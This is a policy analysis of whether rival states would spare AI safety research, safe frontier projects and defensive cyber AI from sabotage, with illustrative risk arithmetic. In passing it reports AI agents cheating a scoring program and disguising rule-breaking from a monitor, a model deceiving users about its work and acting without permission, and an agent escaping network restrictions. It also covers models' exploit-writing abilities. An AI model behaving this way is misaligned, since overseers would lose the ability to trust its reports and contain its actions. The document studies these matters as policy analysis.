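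A rival has reason to treat security research differently from other safety research. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a regime built on threats of sabotage largely needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for states to watch and sabotage one another. A state that relied on such threats would be unlikely to exempt security research that could stop it from carrying them out.

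### The case for protection

The argument for leaving alignment research alone has three steps:

1. Losing control of a very capable AI system would harm every state.
2. Safety research makes that less likely.
3. A state that attacks its rival's safety research therefore puts itself in greater danger.

Governments may accept the first step without giving it much weight. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying in July that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". But in *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Chinese policymakers worry less than American AI executives about AI threatening humanity's existence. They seem to think that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and for now they worry more about deepfakes, social unrest and challenges to the Communist Party.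 A government with those priorities wouldn't give up much to protect alignment research.

The second step depends on what developers do with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with two changing levels, the most capable system a developer could handle safely and the most capable system it has built. Safety research raises the first level. Evaluation mostly helps the developer measure both levels, which is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping when the second overtakes the first.

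They add that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models. By that reasoning, a threat that slowed frontier projects could improve safety more than an exemption for safety research would. But the threat could also reduce safety if it drove the projects into secrecy.

The third step has a more serious weakness, because a state may fear a superintelligence that its rival controls as well as one that nobody controls. Suppose it puts the chance that its rival builds superintelligence at 20 per cent, with an even chance that the rival then keeps control. It expects to lose 100 if nobody is in control and 60 if its rival is. These numbers are illustrative, and they give an expected loss of

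0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 16

If alignment research raises the chance of control to 70 per cent, the expected loss falls:

0.2 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60) = 14.4

The state should leave this research alone. But if the same research also makes the project more likely to succeed, raising the chance of superintelligence to 25 per cent, the expected loss becomes

0.25 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60) = 18

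which is worse than if the research had never happened. And a government that feared domination as much as loss of control would gain nothing from its rival's alignment work even if the work didn't speed anything up.

Protecting alignment research is difficult to justify under MAIM, which rests largely on fear of a rival with sole control of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that one danger may rise as the other falls, so learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely. The case for protection is therefore much stronger for research whose results every state can use, and for research that doesn't bring superintelligence closer.

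### When safety methods raise capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety method that also improved AI products. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from people's comparisons of short video clips, though nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. The aim was partly safety, since a system that learns from human judgement is less likely to pursue a badly written goal.

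OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a much smaller model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with similar methods, came out later that year and set off a commercial boom in AI.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this method as an example of safety research with "capability externalities", meaning that it also improves performance. Much of the improvement probably came from making what the model already knew easier to use. That may not reassure a rival, since a more useful model can do more economic or military work, and its sales can pay for a larger successor. The safety benefit may also run out before the performance benefit does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that most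 current alignment techniques, including this one, are expected to work only up to a certain level of capability.

They also give two reasons why safety research might need frontier models. Results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and a highly capable model could do some of the research itself. If a government accepts both reasons, a promise to protect alignment research also seems to cover the frontier project that supplies the models.

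Protecting safety research would also give companies a reason to reclassify other work as safety research. A developer that had to justify a large new training run could say that its alignment team needed a stronger model to study, and this might well be true. A rival would have to judge the purpose of the work, as with protective research on germs.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

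An experiment from August 2026 shows how similar the two kinds of work can be. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to do alignment research with little human guidance. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, and worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

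For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. They shared their findings and could build on one another's code. The target models had roughly 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

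The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.91 on a test would have closed 85 per cent of the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and the combined score was zero if any one failed to improve. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

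Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each of the ten failures. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the improved models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the researchers could not revise theirs, and because the highest of 150 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. On deception, Anthropic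 reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with an average of 20 per cent for the human ideas, but the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

A second experiment came closer to what a rival might fear. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. The experiment covered ten measured failures rather than alignment in general, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training. But it showed one AI system improving the behaviour of a stronger one. A foreign intelligence agency might read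 that as self-improvement, as the headline of TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) suggests.

### Could a rival tell the difference?

A developer could turn this system towards capability research by changing what it rewards. The scoring program already includes a mathematics test that every method must pass. If the developer rewarded higher marks on it, the agents could keep reading papers, writing code and training models as before. Chen and colleagues did not report trying this, and it might work less well, but the equipment would look the same from outside.

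It would also be very hard to see. If all 1,601 methods in the study took the full half-hour, on chips running at the rate used earlier for an H100, the training would have needed

1,601 × 1,800 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

This figure excludes the computing needed to run the agents. It is about an eighth of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval for a single run, and five chips are well below the draft's limit of 16 for an unmonitored site. Research on this scale wouldn't produce a frontier model, but it could find better algorithms that shorten breakout time.

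Inspectors inside the laboratory would have more evidence. The agent's paper was frozen before each run, so nobody could rewrite its purpose afterwards, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. Inspectors could read both, check which tests the agents were trying to improve, and repeat a sample of the runs, each of which takes half an hour. They still couldn't rule out a second copy of the system with a different goal. Anthropic has released the software publicly, so a rival can study it, but anyone can also adapt it.

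The agents themselves occasionally tried to mislead the monitor. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most involved resubmitting the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of those eight reached the top three, though Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. If an exemption depended on what agents wrote about their own research, a developer could break its terms without intending to.

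### What MIRI's draft restricts

Since limits on chips and training would miss such work, MIRI's draft also restricts research directly. Scher and colleagues aim the restriction at research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. Article VIII lists:

- training methods that would greatly increase general capability or drastically reduce the computing power it requires
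- ways to train models outside monitored sites or to get around the training limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund it, teach it, publish it or host it for someone else.

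Article VIII doesn't mention alignment or interpretability, so both appear to be allowed unless a project falls into one of the listed categories. A method for stopping a model from flattering its users would probably be allowed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would be a harder case if someone discovered it today, because it changed how well general-purpose models could perform. Researchers could ask the technical body what was allowed, and the body could change the boundary as conditions changed. Governments would also set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, which would help an alignment team that found a much cheaper way to train models and didn't want to publish it.

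The draft is stricter about testing new ideas on larger models. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, and they would treat a new method as evidence of restricted research. An alignment team would presumably need approval before trying a new method at that scale, or inspectors could mistake it for a violator.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organizations whose projects were hard to distinguish from restricted research. An alignment laboratory would be an obvious candidate for auditing. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware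 could escape notice.

Automation makes that problem worse. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid a human researcher. Interviews and employment records are much less informative when a small team can direct hundreds of agents.

Scher and colleagues think automating alignment research might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early AI systems doing this research might not be able to solve the problem, and might not be trustworthy or controllable enough to help. The draft would instead give human researchers more time, possibly decades. One condition for lifting its restrictions could be years of success in alignment research, but researchers would have to achieve this without the stronger models that some of them say they need.

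### Sorting the research

A rival deciding which safety research to spare could ask whether a project needs a new frontier model and whether its results would speed up development of the next one.

| | Unlikely to speed up the next model | Likely to speed up the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models are enough | Testing released models for deception; developing ways to verify agreements | Training methods that also make models cheaper or more capable; general-purpose research agents |
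| A new frontier model is needed | Testing whether safeguards still work on a stronger model | Using a stronger model to help build and align its successor |

Research in the top left is the easiest to exempt because a rival would gain almost nothing by attacking it. Work in the bottom right may be intelligence recursion done for a good reason, but that reason would do little to protect a rival if the work went wrong. Testing a new frontier model is valuable once the model exists, but exempting the tests shouldn't permit anyone to build the model. Whether a demonstrably safe frontier project deserves its own exemption is a separate question.

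Some projects belong in more than one place. The agents' fixes for small models belong near the top left, while the software that found them belongs in the top right. Interpretability research might help a developer discover that a model is deceiving its users, or make the next model more efficient. Answering the second question also requires a forecast, and few people watching a simulated robot do a backflip in 2017 would have predicted ChatGPT. An exemption would need a way to reconsider a project if its results differed from what was expected.

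### Choosing a rule

A blanket exemption for safety research would be simple to announce, but a company could label almost any frontier work as safety research. A list of exempt activities would be safer if it defined them narrowly, such as "testing commercially available models for deception", and limited the chips that each project could use. Someone would have to update the list, as the technical body would in MIRI's draft.

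Protecting only published or shared work would address the weakness in the third step of the argument. If a rival receives the results, sabotage would harm its own access to useful research, and it can see that the developer isn't keeping an advantage to itself. Some scientific contact already exists to build on. Bucknall and colleagues report that China became the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and has remained so, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that Chinese output of papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times. It also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year.

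Publishing safety research also has drawbacks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that sharing it can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help a rival catch up. Tests of whether a model can assist with biological or nuclear weapons may involve secrets that no government would publish. A paper published after the work is finished can't protect the laboratory during the work, so researchers would have to register their plans beforehand and let the rival check that they followed them.

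In a joint laboratory, each government could see the work as it happened, and an attacker would endanger its own scientists. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable subjects for cooperation. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, which were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. A method for checking what a data centre is doing might also be shared without revealing much, whereas joint work on aligning a company's newest model would expose far more.

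Cooperation also gives each side a chance to spy on the other or plant hidden flaws in shared software. Former American officials have argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That may persuade Americans to take part, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology, The Korea Times reports. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. A joint laboratory that gave Chinese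 researchers generous access to American models would face immediate objections in Washington.

Even companies in the same country find it hard to cooperate on safety testing. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the US and Chinese governments to discuss how to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but not technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September's summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

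A first joint laboratory would therefore do better to work on verification, using models that anyone can download. Neither side would have to reveal its best system, and both would need the results to check compliance with any wider exemption.

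## Whether verified safety measures could exempt a frontier project

A developer might argue that its frontier project is safe and ask rivals to spare all of it. As evidence, it could open its records, let outsiders test its models and report whatever went wrong. Good evidence might be enough if rivals feared only an accident, but a state may also fear what its rival would do with a superintelligence that worked as intended.

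### Two dangers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether the rival lost control of it or kept it. That leads to an argument against exempting safe projects:

1. An uncontrolled superintelligence threatens every state.
2. A controlled one threatens its owner's rivals.
3. Safety measures remove only the first danger.
4. Rivals therefore keep a reason to disable even a perfectly safe project.

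In the earlier illustration about alignment research, a state expected to lose 16 from a rival's project that had a 20 per cent chance of producing superintelligence. If the rival could guarantee control, a success would cost the state 60, and its expected loss would be

0.2 × 60 = 12

so even perfect safety would remove only a quarter of the danger. A government that thinks loss of control is a remote prospect, as Chinese policymakers seem to, would put the improvement lower still.

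A stronger version of the argument holds that reliable control makes domination easier. A government would hesitate to give its cyber forces or missile defences to a system it could not trust, but it could use a trustworthy one at once. Proof of safety would also reassure the owner's allies, who might otherwise have pressed it to stop. If reliable control raised the rival's loss from domination from 60 to 90, the expected loss would be

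0.2 × 90 = 18

and the rival would have been better off facing the unsafe project. With these numbers, safety helps the rival only if the loss from domination stays below 80.

Neither version shows that a rival would attack, because an attack also has downsides for the rival. Suppose the downsides of sabotage amount to 7, and it has an even chance of preventing the whole loss. The expected benefit of sabotage is 8 against the original project, so the rival attacks, but only 6 against the perfectly safe one, so the rival holds back. A safety guarantee can thus protect a project from attack even though it leaves most of the danger. In the stronger version, however, the expected benefit is 9, which is more than 7, so the rival attacks.

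The second premise depends on the owner having a large lead. IFP, an American think tank, treats concentration of power as a separate risk from loss of control. In a scenario it calls speculative, this concentration might arise when a leading company automates its research and the models it uses internally pull further and further ahead of the ones it sells. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will come in many small steps, the gap may never become large enough to frighten a rival into acting.

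### Measures that might reduce both dangers

The third premise is true only if safety measures do nothing except keep an AI system obedient. Some proposals would also limit how much power an obedient system gives its owner.

One is a ceiling on capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it went far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each in a series of thresholds, and the test for the first threshold would focus on whether they can monitor their models.

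A ceiling that applied to every developer would reduce both dangers, but it would have to limit quantity as well as quality. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. On paper, that is

100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000

top researchers, although no single copy needs to be cleverer than the best human. A rival would want a limit on chips too.

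It would also want a measure of capability that it could check. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. If p is the probability that a model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI produced its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. InfoCom adds that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

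Verified limits on use are less promising. A developer could promise to apply its system to medicine and never to weapons, and let inspectors read the instructions it gives the system. Rivals could punish a breach while the system was still too weak to defeat them. They would need the limit most once the system was strong enough to do so, but by then they could no longer enforce it.

Sharing the benefits has a similar weakness. A rival that received new medicines and cheaper energy would suffer less economically, but its armed forces would be no safer. Sharing the system itself would end the monopoly, but it would also create a second place where people could lose control of the system.

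A slower pace would give rivals time to notice a growing lead and respond. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP examined their letter and proposed that experts first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks. If a company crossed one of the resulting thresholds, incentives would steer its chips and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Spreading existing AI would also narrow the gap between a company's internal models and everyone else's.

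IFP notes that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today, which would leave rivals less time than "pacing" suggests. It also wants the US to extend its lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to gain leverage. IFP recommends drawing up joint guidelines with China, but Beijing could reasonably suspect it of wanting a slower race in which China stays behind.

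An off-switch that several states held jointly could, in principle, stop a project whether its owner had lost control of it or was abusing it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a switch OpenAI built for its own use that can block further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop it. If Control Room becomes unavailable, no job can get output from a model. Such a switch would protect a foreign government only if that government held a key and knew that no copy of the model was running elsewhere.

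### What a safety case would have to prove

A rival willing to accept some of these measures would still need evidence that the project was under control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in dangerous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

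A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the run will not cause unacceptable harm. Three claims could support it: that training does not reward misbehaviour, that a model which misbehaves anyway cannot escape its test environment, and that monitors will catch the misbehaviour in time. The developer has to give evidence for each, and a critic can dispute any of them.

OpenAI adopted roughly this outline in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, sets out the procedure:

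- Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent, looking for holes and giving an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it.
- A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the company publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

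By November, OpenAI required every research job that runs AI agents to have an approved safety case, Raj reports. These are real constraints, but OpenAI's own staff apply them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. A rival worried about intelligence recursion would most want to know about internal use.

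*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post in the AI newsletter thezvi, praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. It calls for counting any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if the safeguards stop it. This would matter to a rival too, because a count of successful escapes gives little indication of how often the safeguards alone prevented one.

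### How far developers can check their own models

Safety cases rest on several layers of protection, and a little arithmetic shows why each layer matters. Suppose that training fails to prevent a dangerous action 10 per cent of the time, that containment fails in 10 per cent of those cases, and that monitors miss 10 per cent of what gets through. The chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

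If monitors missed half instead, the result would be 0.005, five times as high. These figures are illustrative. Multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently, but a more capable model may be better at defeating all the layers at once.

OpenAI's statements suggest that at least two of the layers have problems. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends more heavily on containment and monitoring. Monitoring works best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do, for example that it intends to cheat. But Altman and Brockman say models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

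Testing before release has gaps as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, able to work on tasks for a long time, that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. Engineers normally learn this way, but it means the safety case for a new kind of model may be wrong when the developer signs it.

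In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had and had not done for users, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

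This is encouraging for a customer or a regulator, because the tests found a problem and the company gave up a product. A rival might be less reassured, because a company can withhold an unsafe product and still continue the frontier project that produced it. OpenAI had already trained the model, and it hopes to use the same base for further reinforcement learning.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

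Outside evaluators could reduce the need to rely on a developer's own claims. Anthropic pledged in September to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such arrangements in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

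According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

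Apollo's terms are the most detailed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that tough testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

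Some researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement.

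Wider access would improve the evidence on loss of control but would not address the second danger. All four of Apollo's claims concern whether models obey their developer. If Apollo confirmed all four, Beijing would have good reason to believe that OpenAI's models reliably do what an American company wants. Under the stronger version of the argument from two dangers, that could make Beijing more anxious.

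OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, ITPro reports. Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in September, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it, and it gives foreign governments no right to see the audit results.

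### Persuading a regulator and persuading a rival

A home regulator can work with incomplete evidence because the law gives it ways to get more. A court can order a company to hand over documents and punish it for lying. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. A foreign rival has no such courts, and it also has to consider that the company and its government might be deceiving it together.

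OpenAI's policy proposals would do little to close that gap. The company wants the US government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, but not to approve or block the models, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It has also asked Washington to lead work on international standards. These could give governments a common definition of good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A common definition would be useful in any negotiation over an exemption, but China is not among the eight countries that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists as possible partners. The American companies Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027.

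Even American companies cannot judge one another's safety. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A Chinese intelligence agency reading the same published documents as OpenAI is unlikely to know more about those laboratories' safety practices.

Actions that set a developer back may persuade a rival more than documents do. After an agent in training got past network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If a rival could confirm that the chips had stopped, it could take this as a sign that the company will sometimes put safety first. It would still not know whether the company would pause if that meant giving up a decisive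 lead over China.

At present, a safety record could support an exemption only for a limited project, such as a named training run below agreed ceilings on capability and chips. The run would have to be modest enough for rivals to tolerate its success. Above those ceilings, rivals would still fear domination, even with better evidence of control.

Incident reports would be valuable evidence under such an exemption, because a developer has little reason to invent bad news about itself. But they also raise a rival's estimate of the danger. If one report could end the exemption or trigger an attack, the developer would have a strong reason to hide incidents. The threatening state would therefore have to promise in advance that if the developer reported an incident promptly and contained it, the incident would lead to a pause and an investigation but would not end the exemption.

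## Defensive cyber and military AI between rivals

A government that fears sabotage has good reason to use AI to find flaws in its own software, and one that fears attack will want AI to help it spot incoming missiles. Both can call these systems defensive, but a rival has to decide whether to believe that claim. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that whether a state can make itself safer without making others less safe depends largely on whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

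### Jervis's four cases

Jervis was writing about the security dilemma, in which the arms that one state buys for protection frighten others into arming too. He thought its severity depended on two conditions: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether forces built for defence look different from forces built for attack. Together they give four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
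|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis tempts each side to strike first | Peaceful states still alarm one another, but can afford to react slowly |
| Attack and defence look different | Aggression can succeed, but preparations for it give warning | Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Jervis conceded that few weapons are purely defensive. Egypt relied on air defences to attack Israel in 1973, even though anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range. But he thought rough distinctions were possible. Forces that cannot move, such as fortresses, are mostly defensive, while weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

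### Finding flaws in software

In cyber security, attackers and defenders start with the same work. Both look for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. Both may then write an exploit, working code that uses the flaw, because defenders often need one to prove that the flaw is serious. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender reports the flaw so that the software's maker can patch it, while the attacker keeps it secret. Jervis would have called a secret exploit offensive because it depends on surprise, but a defender could have included the same code in a bug report.

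It is less clear whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose a network has 1,000 exploitable flaws and its owner's AI finds and patches 95 per cent of them. If an attacker's AI has a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the remaining 50, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

If the owner patches 99.5 per cent, five flaws remain and the chance falls to about 0.41. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that AI will favour defenders only if they are very thorough and patch quickly.

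The best public tests measure the ability to attack. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models attempted a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

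The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. A model that succeeded 45 per cent of the time would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models exceeded that trend.

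The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. The institute therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A high score also does not show whether the model is meant for defense or attack, because a company might hire someone to attempt the same 32-step attack to test its own security.

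OpenAI went further in September, when it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws and build working exploits in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploit writing. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. These are OpenAI's own results, but a company has little commercial reason to give its product a rating that restricts sales.

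### One model with two levels of safeguards

Developers have responded by giving defenders more access than the public. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. It planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

On 1 September, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, according to the *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but software examines the model's internal activity during each conversation and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a second model, which can block it. On most services, an older and weaker model then answers instead. Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. At launch these were life scientists, and Anthropic planned to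 add cyber security specialists soon.

Anthropic's tests suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. With safeguards off, its models searched 228 open-source projects for unknown flaws:

| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw | Targets it fully exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

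The three models were almost equal at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of more than four times as many targets as Opus 5. Anthropic's rules roughly follow this distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. Fable users may search source code for flaws, but the safeguards are designed to block harmful exploitation.

If a rival drew the same line and tolerated models that find flaws but cannot exploit them, a state could still find flaws with a tolerated model and give them to a restricted one to exploit. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 started from crashes that an older model had found in the Firefox browser and wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

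A foreign government could verify only part of Anthropic's arrangement. It could buy a Fable subscription and confirm that the safeguards block its requests, but it couldn't learn who was using Mythos that way. Inspecting the weights wouldn't help, since Fable and Mythos have the same ones. The government would need to check the safeguards on every server that runs the model, see the list of vetted users, and confirm that nobody was running a copy elsewhere. Even then, Anthropic could switch the safeguards off without further training, so breakout time would be close to zero.

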